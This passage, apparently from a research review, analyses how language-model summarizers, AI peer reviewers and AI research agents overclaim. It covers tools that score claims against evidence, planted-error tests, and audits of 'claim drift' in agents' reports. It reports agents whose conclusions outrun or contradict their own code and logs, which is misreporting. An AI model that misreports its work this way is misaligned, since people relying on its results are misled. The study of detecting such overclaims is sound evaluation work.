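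Asking for accuracy mostly broadened the claims in the 2025 summaries but added qualifications in the 2026 revisions. The difference in task may explain this, but the two studies also used different models and wording, and neither had one model both summarize and revise the same papers. A summary must leave out most details, so qualifiers are easily lost, while a request to make a paragraph withstand criticism encourages adding more. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment here tests it.

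A single answer can also overstate one thing and understate another. GPT-6-Astra's answer to Zyskind's imagined researcher, that earlier papers had done most of the research, overstated what those papers had achieved and understated how much was still open. A tool that gave the whole answer one score for confidence could average the two errors and rate the tone as about right.

### Why counting hedges doesn't measure accuracy

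A summary can add a hedge and widen a claim's scope in the same sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the models' overgeneralized claims often included words such as "suggests" and "may". For example, "The drug may help patients" is hedged but still extends the trial's result to all patients, while "Of the 100 patients on the drug, 60 improved" is exactly right without a hedge.

Counting hedges also doesn't show which claims they qualify. Suppose two write-ups each make one well-supported claim and one speculative claim, and each contains a single "may". If the first write-up applies it to the speculative claim and the second applies it to the well-supported one, the second understates one finding and overstates the other. For the same reason, the decline that Jang and colleagues measured could mean that authors dropped necessary caution, deleted redundant phrases or reported firmer results.

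Liao and colleagues compare each qualification with the paragraph that the model received, which is better than only counting qualifications. The comparison can still mislead, because a paragraph rarely contains all the evidence for its claims. Their annotators checked 60 qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph, and after reading the full paper, both annotators judged 16 of them warranted.

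## Can the strength of a claim be scored against the paper's own evidence?

In January 2026 Joseph James and colleagues released *RIGOURATE*, a system that compares the main claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the whole paper instead of a single paragraph. It scores each claim from 0 (no exaggeration) to 1 (major exaggeration). A slightly inflated claim can score 0.2, whereas a claim-verification system has to label it either supported or unsupported.

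### From abstract to score

The system first selects the sentences that present the paper's own contributions, leaving out background and earlier work. This step covers the abstract, which SciClaimEval mostly missed. A second model, a reranker, sorts material from the body of the paper by how likely it is to support each claim. A third model takes the claim, the top-ranked sentences and any relevant tables or figures, and outputs a score with a short reason.

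For the invented team's claim that "A reasons better in general", the evidence should include the table of six scores and the description of the dataset. The score should then be high, because results from one dataset can't support "in general".

The instructions for the evidence search ask only for material that supports the claim or gives context for it. If the team had written deep in the paper that A's lead vanished on a second dataset, a model following those instructions would leave that sentence out, and the scorer would miss the best reason to give the claim a high score. The design is therefore better at detecting thin support than evidence against a claim.

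The search also misses a lot of supporting material. After training, the best reranker's top 20 items included 48% of the items labelled as supporting a claim, up from 41%. The top 20 could not have included them all, since the average claim had about 27.

### Labels from eight models

James and colleagues took 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine learning conferences. Eight open language models labelled the claims and evidence and supplied the scores. The instructions for the models define overclaiming as a matter of wording, but also tell them to mention insufficient experiments and missing details when giving a reason, so a high score may partly reflect those gaps in the paper.

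The models scored claims from the paper alone and again with its peer reviews. With the reviews, 73% of the claims that had scored below 0.3 went up, and 79% of those that had scored above 0.7 went down. The reviews may have corrected extreme scores, but some of this change would happen anyway, because when something is measured twice with random error, the lowest first scores tend to rise and the highest tend to fall. The models' scores also correlated more closely with each other once the models had the reviews. This could be because the models had become more accurate or just because they had all read the same opinions.

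To check that no single model dominated, the team removed each one in turn and recalculated the averages. The scores moved by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. That sounds reassuring, but removing one model from eight can't move an average very far. If m is the average of all eight scores and x is the score from the removed model, then

change in average = (m − x) / 7

If the panel's score is a simple average and every model scored every claim, a shift of 0.02 to 0.03 means individual models were typically 0.13 to 0.21 from that average. The check also can't detect a bias that all eight models share.

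Human validation covered at most 60 of the 10,641 sets of claims and evidence. Two experts each assessed 30 sets, with an agreement of 0.62. If that coefficient can be treated as an ordinary correlation, a sample of 30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Averaging can also hide disagreement about what counts as an overclaim. In *K-Bench* (2026), three models judged the same 1,602 runs by AI agents working on scientific requests. Of these runs, 54.4% were tagged for overclaiming by at least one judge, but only 12.9% by all three. From these figures, agreement is about 0.36 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whole runs, which is a different task, but their disagreement is a reason to be wary of treating an average of model opinions as the truth.

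### Measuring agreement between scores

Precision and recall suit yes-or-no flags. For scores on a continuous scale, James and colleagues mainly use the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of scores match:

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, s_x² and s_y² the variances, and s_xy the covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means the two scores in every pair are identical.

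Suppose the reference scores for three claims are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, because the model orders and spaces the claims correctly. But each of its scores is 0.3 too high. The variances and the covariance are all about 0.0267, so

CCC = (2 × 0.0267) / (0.0267 + 0.0267 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.37

The coefficient also penalizes scores that cluster near the middle of the scale. A model that gave every claim the same mid-range score could have a small average error, but its concordance would be 0. InternVL3.5-38B had the second-smallest average error (0.161) of the models tested without extra training, but its concordance was only 0.347.

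The best of those untuned models, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, both reached 0.493. The team then trained three much smaller models on its labels.

| Model | CCC before training | CCC after training on text | CCC after training on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.106 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.317 |

After training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than GPT-5-mini, but this doesn't show that it judges overclaiming better. It was trained on scores from the same eight models that supplied the test answers, while GPT-5-mini was not and lost marks whenever it disagreed with them, even if it was right. The training and test papers were separate, and no NeurIPS papers were used in training, so what Qwen3-VL-8B learned did carry over to new papers. It may have learned to spot overclaims, or to imitate the eight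 models. The comparison also predates today's strongest models, so 0.493 is not an upper limit for untuned models.

### Four versions of one finding

A small case study by James and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a checker can detect overclaiming when every number is genuine. They took a claim from one paper, wrote stronger and weaker versions of it, and had their trained Qwen model score each version against the same evidence.

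*On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2023) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, which researchers can treat as points in space. Contrastive learning trains a model to place related texts close together and unrelated ones further apart. The paper reports that during this training the embeddings move towards the origin, the point where every number is zero.

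| Version of the claim | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that the movement is one of several processes organizing the space | 0.10 | The evidence supports it |
| The space moves towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined (the paper's own wording) | 0.20 | It omits the conditions, such as a training setting called temperature |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.60 | The evidence shows a trend and does not directly address those regions |
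| The authors "formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 | The evidence is plots and correlations, with no proof |

The order is right, and the reasons are sensible. The objection to "formally prove" is especially good, because it identifies the kind of evidence the claim needs and the paper lacks.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.20 means little because the model's average error on the test set was about 0.15. The larger gaps are more convincing, but they come from four sentences about one paper. Xiao, the paper's first author, also helped build RIGOURATE, so neither the choice of paper nor the approval of the reasons was independent.

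### Does the score depend on evidence or wording?

The case study changed the wording and kept the evidence fixed. A model could produce the same ranking without reading the evidence if it had learned that "formally prove" is usually an exaggeration and "suggest" usually isn't. Ruling this out requires a test that keeps the wording fixed and changes the evidence.

The invented team's claim that "A significantly outperforms B" shows how this would work. With three runs of each method, p was about 0.29. Suppose the team instead ran each method 16 times and again found averages of 72 and 71 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

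t = (72 − 71) / √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 2.83

and p is about 0.008, so the sentence would be justified. A scorer that used the evidence should give it a much lower score than before. A scorer that reacted to the word "significantly" would give it the same score both times.

James and colleagues do not report such a test, or one in which the model sees only the claim. Some of their results suggest that wording matters. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images, had a concordance of 0.463 without extra training, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B (0.456) and well above GLM-4.5V (0.358), both of which could see the figures and tables. The team infers that "linguistic cues alone capture part of the signal". But DeepSeek-R1 may still have used the evidence, because it had sentences from the body of the paper, which often state the results. Adding images also raised concordance by 0.05 to 0.09 for the three trained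 models.

High-scoring claims contained more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely". This could be because authors use such words when they overclaim, or because the annotating models raise a claim's score whenever the words appear. Thelwall also used one of the eight annotators, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate the strength of claims in journals. It rated claims in the formal sciences strongest and those in the humanities and social sciences weakest. Thelwall notes that a model could base such ratings on hedges or even on the topic.

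Research on medical claims gives more direct evidence that a score can reflect a claim's wording rather than the evidence for it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 open models thousands of clinical claims without the studies behind them. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could partly recover how strong the evidence was, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The signal came largely from the words in the claims, and it did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. When asked directly, the models graded the evidence no better than chance.

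A scorer that relied on wording could therefore do well on papers like those it trained on and fail elsewhere. Testing on held-out NeurIPS papers only partly checks for this, because they resemble ICLR papers in subject and style. James and colleagues acknowledge that other fields may require changes to the system. They did not select papers for being written by AI, so their results don't show how well the system would score a manuscript from an AI research agent, whose phrasing may differ.

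The case study also changed the meaning of claims as well as their tone. "We formally prove" is a different claim from "we find", and "one of several" adds a qualification that the original lacked. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, isolates tone by rewriting papers to sound more or less confident while keeping their scope, evidence and scientific meaning the same. Testing RIGOURATE on similar rewrites would show how much its scores depend on tone alone.

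### A scorer that searches for counter-evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) presents a graded score for AI-written reports that synthesize published documents. The evidence therefore comes from the sources a report cites, not from the agent's own experiments. In the paper, "smoothing" means drawing conclusions that are more decisive or broader than those sources justify.

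SmoothScore searches the cited documents twice for each conclusion. A "support" agent collects evidence for it, and a "skeptic" agent looks for contradictions, limits and successful alternatives, which RIGOURATE's instructions leave out. The system then groups the findings by topic, so that evidence for and against the same point is together, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

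One report, for instance, claimed that three techniques together would let very large models run without a sharp rise in delay. The cited papers showed that each technique could cut costs in some settings, but none had tested all three together. The claim scored 3, the level at which Singha Roy and colleagues consider smoothing to be material. Dycke and Gurevych locate overclaiming in this kind of gap between claim and evidence.

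The table gives results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% |

The number of sources cited probably doesn't explain much of the difference in scores between systems. It could matter because a skeptic can find a qualification to almost any claim, especially in a long list of sources, and Gemini cited far more documents than the GPT models. Systems that cited more documents did tend to score worse (correlation 0.37), but among reports by the same system the correlation was only 0.03.

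The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Two annotators scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. The judge was within one point of the first annotator on 93% of claims, and the two annotators were within one point of each other on 96%. But the first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, so by that annotator's standard, more than a third of the judge's flags were false alarms.

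Another experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues gives some evidence on whether this judge merely rewards cautious wording. When they told Luna to match its claims to the evidence, its average score fell only from 1.95 to 1.88. When they also gave it the full text of the documents it had cited, the average fell to 1.52. If the judge merely rewarded hedges, the instructions alone should have lowered the score more. The result was less clear for Sonnet 5, whose average fell from 2.54 to 2.23 with instructions alone and to 1.78 with both. Access to the documents may also have helped the models write more convincing hedges, so a test with fixed wording and altered evidence would still be useful.

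### Using a high score

James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a prompt for closer human review, not as grounds for rejecting a paper. With an average error of 0.15, a claim that scores 0.5 could easily have a reference score of 0.35 or 0.65. They also report no precision or recall for any cutoff, so an editor who examined every claim scoring above 0.6 would not know how many false alarms to expect or how many overclaims the cutoff would miss.

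The written reason is more useful to that editor than the number because it identifies the disputed words and the missing evidence. In the case study, someone could check the objection to "formally prove" by looking for a proof in the paper. But some of the reasons in the dataset may omit the criticism that changed the score, because the annotating models were allowed to consider peer reviews but not to mention them.

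## Do AI reviewers notice inflated claims?

The scorer in *RIGOURATE* assesses one claim at a time. An AI reviewer, a language-model system that produces a review or a score, must read the whole paper and identify what to criticize. Researchers test whether it notices inflated claims by altering a paper in a known way and checking whether the review changes.

### 391 harmful edits and 540 harmless ones

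Dycke and Gurevych applied their model of research logic to 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mapped each paper's findings, conclusions and results, then broke one link between them and edited the rest of the text to match. This produced three damaged versions of most papers, one for each type of edit.

| Type of edit | What the model did | Example |
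|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turned a correlation into a cause, reversed a cause, or dropped a condition | A system that beat certain named kinds of model now beats "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain in accuracy is joined by "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | Weakened or negated a result | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

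Only the finding edits leave every number unchanged. Someone with the experiment's records could catch the invented 7% or the altered 0.807 by tracing numbers, but could not catch "all existing models" that way. Even some finding edits are not overclaims, because swapping cause and effect changes a claim without making it stronger.

The 540 harmless edits changed spelling, grammar or layout, or switched sentences between active and passive voice. They are a control, because a language model may write a different review after any change to the paper. The test is whether harmful edits change the reviews more than harmless ones do.

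Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 AI reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with simple prompts, a multi-agent system, and two models trained on real peer reviews. They measured how many comments concerned the research logic, what share of the statements were positive, and the overall score. A reviewer that detected the damage should comment more on the logic, make fewer positive statements, and give a lower score.

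After correction for multiple testing, no reviewer reacted significantly more to the harmful edits on any measure. Before the correction, two of the 36 comparisons (12 reviewers on three measures) had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Human reviewers miss planted flaws too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw.

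### The simulated ideal reviewer

A result like this could also mean that the three measures are not sensitive enough to detect a reaction. To check, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer, which paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for each altered version. For harmful edits, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected the difference, with p-values far below 0.001.

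They also compared the reviewers on a common scale:

z = |H − N| / σ

H and N are the average changes in a review after harmful and harmless edits, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, z was 1.70 for the ideal reviewer and at most 0.13 for the real reviewers.

But the ideal reviewer was also unrealistically consistent. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the original and harmlessly edited papers, the ideal reviewer's points had an average overlap of 0.96, where 1 means that both reviews make exactly the same points. The real reviewers they measured had an overlap of between 0.27 and 0.57, so a change of spelling or layout could change many of the points in a review. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect a consistent reviewer that reports every flaw, but not that it would detect an inconsistent one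 that reports one flaw in five, whose average would move only a fifth as far.

Dycke and Gurevych write that AI reviewers "clearly lack this skill". Their test does not fully support that claim, because it measured average changes and did not count how many reviews mentioned the flaw.

### Finding edits are the hardest to catch

The averages also combine all three types of edit, so they can't show how reviewers handled edits to findings alone. Edits to findings make up only about a third of the 391 edits, because each paper had at most one edit of each type.

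A follow-up, *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), gives the breakdown. It reused 115 of the papers and counted an error as detected if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

| System | Underlying model | Finding edits | Result edits | Conclusion edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% |
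| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 29% | 27% |

AI reviewers sometimes notice broken logic, but most of these systems do worst on edits that change no numbers. The three systems built on the large Qwen3.5 model caught about one in ten edits to findings.

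ProReviewer, the team's own system, did better with a much smaller model. It reads a paper section by section and logs the paper's claims, marking each as still to be verified, supported, weak or invalid. It can change these labels and return to earlier sections as it reads. In the team's example, a paper claims "robustness across domains" in its introduction. The system finds experiments in only one domain and records the gap.

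The system's final reviews still missed about three quarters of the errors. In some of these cases the log contained the error, so the system can notice a flaw without reporting it. Human checkers found that 87.2% of the log entries cited in reviews were faithful to the paper. Some of the others recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave.

### Inserted claims of novelty

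*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to edit 508 accepted papers. The edits added exaggerated claims of originality, such as being "the first" to propose a kind of method, and removed citations to closely related work. GPT-4o then reviewed both the original and edited versions.

The inflated papers scored 0.03 points lower for contribution (on a 1 to 4 scale) and 0.04 points lower overall (on a 1 to 10 scale). Neither difference was significant.

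GPT-4o also acted as a meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply before giving a verdict. It scored the inflated papers 0.08 to 0.47 points higher, depending on the prompt. But adding typos and clumsy phrasing also raised the scores, by 0.06 to 0.47 points, and removing details of the method raised them by 0.09 to 0.48. Something common to all the edits probably caused most of the increase, which casts doubt on Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model took the claims at face value. One possible cause, which they suggest themselves, is that GPT-4o prefers text that it wrote.

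The experiment also tests overclaims of novelty, such as "we are the first," which reviewers cannot refute from a paper's own results. They would need to know the earlier work, and the edit had removed the citations to it.

### Errors planted underneath a claim

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, asked models to find errors in papers rather than write a general review. They took papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the same model then rewrote passages elsewhere in the paper so that the claim no longer held. After filtering, the benchmark had 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

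Five models read the altered papers and each returned up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best. Its top three passages included a match for the planted error in 19.2% of cases, and its top ten did in 39.1%. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 19.8%.

Xi and colleagues removed the easy errors, so these scores are not detection rates for typical ones. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it could find it again or judged it too obvious. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed these filters. The filtering also puts GPT-5 and Gemini at a disadvantage, because each was tested partly on errors it had already failed to find.

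The planted errors undermine the evidence for a claim, whereas an overclaim says more than sound evidence supports. Suppose the invented team's paper says that A scored higher on average. An edit in the style of FLAWS might leave that sentence alone and change the method so that A trains on the test questions, and the scores would no longer be good evidence for the claim. A model could catch this error by recognizing the bad method, without looking at the claim. To catch an overclaim, it has to compare the claim with the evidence.

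### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical research offers a closer match. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines spin as reporting that claims more benefit from a treatment than the evidence supports. The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials from a 2014 study by Boutron and colleagues. In every trial, the main outcome showed no significant benefit, but the abstract made the treatment sound good. Boutron's team had written a neutral version of each abstract.

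One abstract compares two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The original version says that treatment A "was as effective as" the comparator, while the neutral version says that it "was not more effective". Both report the same hazard ratio for the disease getting worse, 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and a p-value of 0.43. These figures are consistent with a moderate benefit, no difference or a small harm, so they don't establish that the treatments are equally good.

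Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. The difference was 0.71 for the human experts in Boutron's study. Every model showed a larger difference than the experts did.

Many of the same models could recognize spin when asked whether an abstract contained it. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even models with accuracy above 80% were more easily swayed by spin than the experts were.

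Yun and colleagues then tried to get the models to use this ability when rating the treatments.

| What the model received | Average effect of spin on the benefit rating |
|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| A request to judge the spin first and then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

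The models did better when they judged the spin themselves than when the prompt contained the correct verdict. This did not hold in a second test, on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. In that test, the correct verdict helped most, cutting the effect from 1.99 to 1.05, and the model's own earlier verdict didn't help.

Even an ideal reader would probably rate the paired abstracts differently, because they differ in more than tone. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract adds two comparisons that don't favor treatment A and drops one that does, so a careful reader should rate it somewhat lower. The experts judged the same abstracts, so this doesn't explain the gap between models and people. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and several were small.

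### The same paper, confident or cautious

The claims themselves change in these abstracts, as in the finding edits, but *Style over Substance?* examines tone alone. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions in both a confident and a cautious style. For example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the cautious one. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

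| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

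All six AI reviewers preferred the confident versions. A paper counted as accepted if its overall score was above 4.5 out of 10. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed their decisions between versions because they gave nearly every paper a high score. Some of the other models' reversals are noise, especially those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores for an identical paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores varied much less (0.49 points), and its reversals were overwhelmingly in one direction.

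Most of the paper's evidence suggests that AI reviewers penalize caution, although its abstract says that they "systematically reward confident rhetoric". The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the confident versions were much closer to the originals than the cautious ones were. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In follow-up tests on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the scores from all three, while removing words of emphasis made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

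AI reviewers' preference for bold claims over hedged ones doesn't help them catch overclaims. Evidence that supports a bold sentence supports its hedged version at least as well. A reviewer that marks papers down for hedging gives authors a reason to remove the "may" from a speculative claim.

This seems to conflict with the finding that AI reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs that GPT-6-Astra had heavily qualified. The type of qualification may explain the difference. GPT-6-Astra often added specific limits that a reviewer might have asked for, whereas the cautious rewrites mostly made the wording more tentative.

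### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Dycke and Gurevych's full comparison, or the spin experiment, on the leading models of 2026. The follow-up with Qwen3.5 comes closest. Newer models have scored much higher, but on different tests with planted errors.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

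Litvak drew on a list of error types that includes faulty causal inference and unjustified generalization, so some of the 100 errors were probably overclaims. The overall score doesn't show how many of these overclaims GPT-5.5 caught. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, was among the weakest on these two types, although it was a leader on statistical errors.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some comments that matched no planted error may describe real faults in the originals, but Litvak did not check them, so the precision is unknown. An author who received 51 comments might miss the one about an inflated claim.

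In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. They ran 12 systems on the altered papers and also on clean copies, to measure false alarms. They sorted the errors into mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues, with no separate category for overclaims. They also chose errors that are objective and easy to locate, and inflated claims are often neither.

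Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) warns that studies of this kind rarely establish that anyone could detect the planted errors. Dycke and Gurevych did have people check a sample of their edits. The checkers judged that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about individual cases, and the edits were highlighted, so they knew where to look.

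### A general review or a direct question

To flag an inflated claim, an AI reviewer given a whole paper has to pick out the claim, find the relevant evidence, compare the two, and decide that the mismatch is worth mentioning. A reviewer asked directly about one claim only has to find the evidence and make the comparison, or just make the comparison if the question includes the evidence.

The spin experiment is the best evidence that what a model is asked to do matters, because it used the same models and the same abstracts for each task. A model could identify spin when asked about it and still be swayed by it when asked about something else. Xi and colleagues cite a smaller example from 2023, in which Liu and Shah planted errors in 13 short papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked to look for errors.

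In the larger studies, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors in FLAWS when asked to look for errors, and TreeReview mentioned 10% of the edits to findings when asked for a review. The difference between these scores doesn't measure the effect of asking for errors instead of a review, because the models, papers and errors also differ, and GPT-5 had ten guesses.

A direct question can also produce false alarms. In the spin experiment, the models with an accuracy near 50% gave the same answer for every abstract. A model that always answers "spin" would catch every case, but it would be useless to an editor because it would also flag every sound abstract. Any system that asks a model about each claim therefore needs testing on sound claims as well as inflated ones.

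*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) builds such questions into the review by extracting the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and checking each one against the methods section. The invented team's methods section would show that A and B differ in more than the memory module, which is reason enough to question "The gain comes from A's memory module". It might not contain the six scores, so a checker that read only that section could miss the problem with "significantly outperforms".

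The missing experiment would give one current model the original papers and the versions with edited findings, ask it to review each one, and then ask it directly about each main claim. Comparing how many edits it catches in each step would show how much the direct question helps, and its answers about the original papers would show how many false alarms the question adds.

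## Do the conclusions of AI research agents follow from their own records?

AI research agents leave plans, code, logs and discarded drafts that an AI reviewer, who is usually given only the finished paper, doesn't see. These records may show that an agent tested a different method from the one it describes, or never ran the comparison its conclusion depends on. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such records to check the claims of four research agents, including XCIENTIST, which they had built themselves.

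### Claim drift

Wang and colleagues define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the evidence it rests on. A claim is accepted if the agent still presents it as supported. An agent can change its design or get a negative result without drift, as long as it updates its claims to match. The audit checks three relations for drift.

| Relation | What has to match | Example of drift |
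|---|---|---|
| Evidence-to-idea | A cited source and what the agent says it showed | A finding from one restricted condition becomes support for a broad design |
| Idea-to-implementation | The method described and the code that ran | The agent tests a replacement for a model but credits the result to an addition to that model |
| Experiment-to-claim | The conclusion and the completed experiments | The agent credits a whole system's gain to one component that it never tested separately |

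Most overclaiming falls under the third relation, which covers a claim's attribution, scope and certainty.

A language model first extracts the main claims from each agent's final records, leaving out hypotheses, plans and withdrawn claims. The system then retrieves code, logs and results for each claim, and a model judges whether this material supports the claim, quoting its evidence. Programs check the quotations, recalculate the numbers and reject any support that consists only of the same claim repeated elsewhere in the report. The system labels each claim supported, drifted or unverifiable, where "unverifiable" means that the available records are not enough to judge the claim.

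If D claims drifted and U were unverifiable out of N, then

audit rate = (D + U) / N

For example, one of the other agents, InternAgent-1.5, made 14 claims about its experiments on heat equations. One drifted and six were unverifiable, so what Wang and colleagues call the "audit claim drift rate" was 7/14, or 50%. The name is unfortunate because most of the claims it counts are not confirmed to have drifted.

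### The counts behind the rates

The agents worked on three tasks: designing a memory system for language-model agents, forecasting traffic, and training neural networks to solve heat equations. For the experiment-to-claim relation, XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 7.5% across the tasks, while the other three systems' rates ranged from 10.0% to 50.0%. The counts below are totals across the three tasks.

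| System | Claims | Drifted | Unverifiable | Audit rate across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 | 11.1–47.4% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 | 38.1–50.0% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 | 10.0–47.6% |
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 | 3.6–7.5% |

Confirmed mismatches were rare, with 6 among the other systems' 171 claims and 1 among XCIENTIST's 137. If all the claims were equally likely to be mismatched, XCIENTIST would have at most one of the seven mismatches about 10% of the time, so these counts can't establish that its conclusions were more accurate. Missing records account for 52 of the other systems' 58 problem claims. The rates of problem claims therefore mainly show that XCIENTIST's conclusions were easier to check, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

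XCIENTIST also had an advantage, because its developers designed it to keep the kind of records that the audit looks for. In a separate experiment, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used auditing agents to check 50 claims from each of three research agents, including DiscoveryAgent itself. The auditors were less accurate on the other two agents' records than on DiscoveryAgent's, which suggests that an agent may do badly in an audit partly because its files are hard to read.

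The rate also depends on which claims an agent makes. InternAgent-1.5 wrote that it could not yet separate the effect of one component from the effect of the random seed. The audit counted this caveat as a claim and correctly marked it supported. But an agent could lower its rate by adding many true caveats while keeping its overclaims.

XCIENTIST's one confirmed mismatch in the table was a rounding error. The agent wrote that its method had cut forecasting errors by 1.06% to 1.75% in tests with missing sensors, but the recalculated range was 1.05% to 1.76%. Its conclusion that the method did better in all those tests was correct.

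### Chasing the missing records

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6-Astra, with web access, search for more evidence on every unverifiable record. This second review covered all three relations.

| | Records reviewed | Supported | Drifted | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other systems | 172 | 113 | 34 | 25 |
| XCIENTIST | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |

About two thirds of the other systems' unresolved records turned out to be supported, and one in five had drifted. Adding the mismatches from the first audit gives 48 in 344 records (14%) for the other systems and 4 in 362 (1.1%) for XCIENTIST. These totals are stronger evidence of a real difference than the original counts. But the published figures combine the three relations, so it is unclear how many of the 34 were unsupported conclusions rather than misused sources or mismatches with the code.

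People checked only 20 records, and could look for evidence that the automated audit had lacked. They kept 14 of the 20 automated labels.

| Automated label | Records | What the human reviewers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | All 5 supported |
| Drifted | 5 | 4 drifted, 1 supported |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 5 supported, 5 still unverifiable |

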